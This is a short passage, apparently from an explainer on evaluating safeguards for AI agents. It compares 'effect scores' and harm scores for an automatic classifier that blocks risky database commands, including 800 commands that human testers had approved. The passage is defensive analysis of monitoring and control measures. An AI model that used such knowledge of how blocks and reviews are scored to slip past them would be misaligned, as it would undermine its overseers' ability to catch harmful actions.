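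An automatic block could still protect the database commands in the meantime. Their low effect score applies only to human review, and Anthropic's classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. But the developer still needs a harm score to notice the problem. Cases with a 5% chance of harm and an 80% stopping rate have the same effect score as the database commands, 0.04, and the developer can tell which of the two needs a better response only from the harm score.
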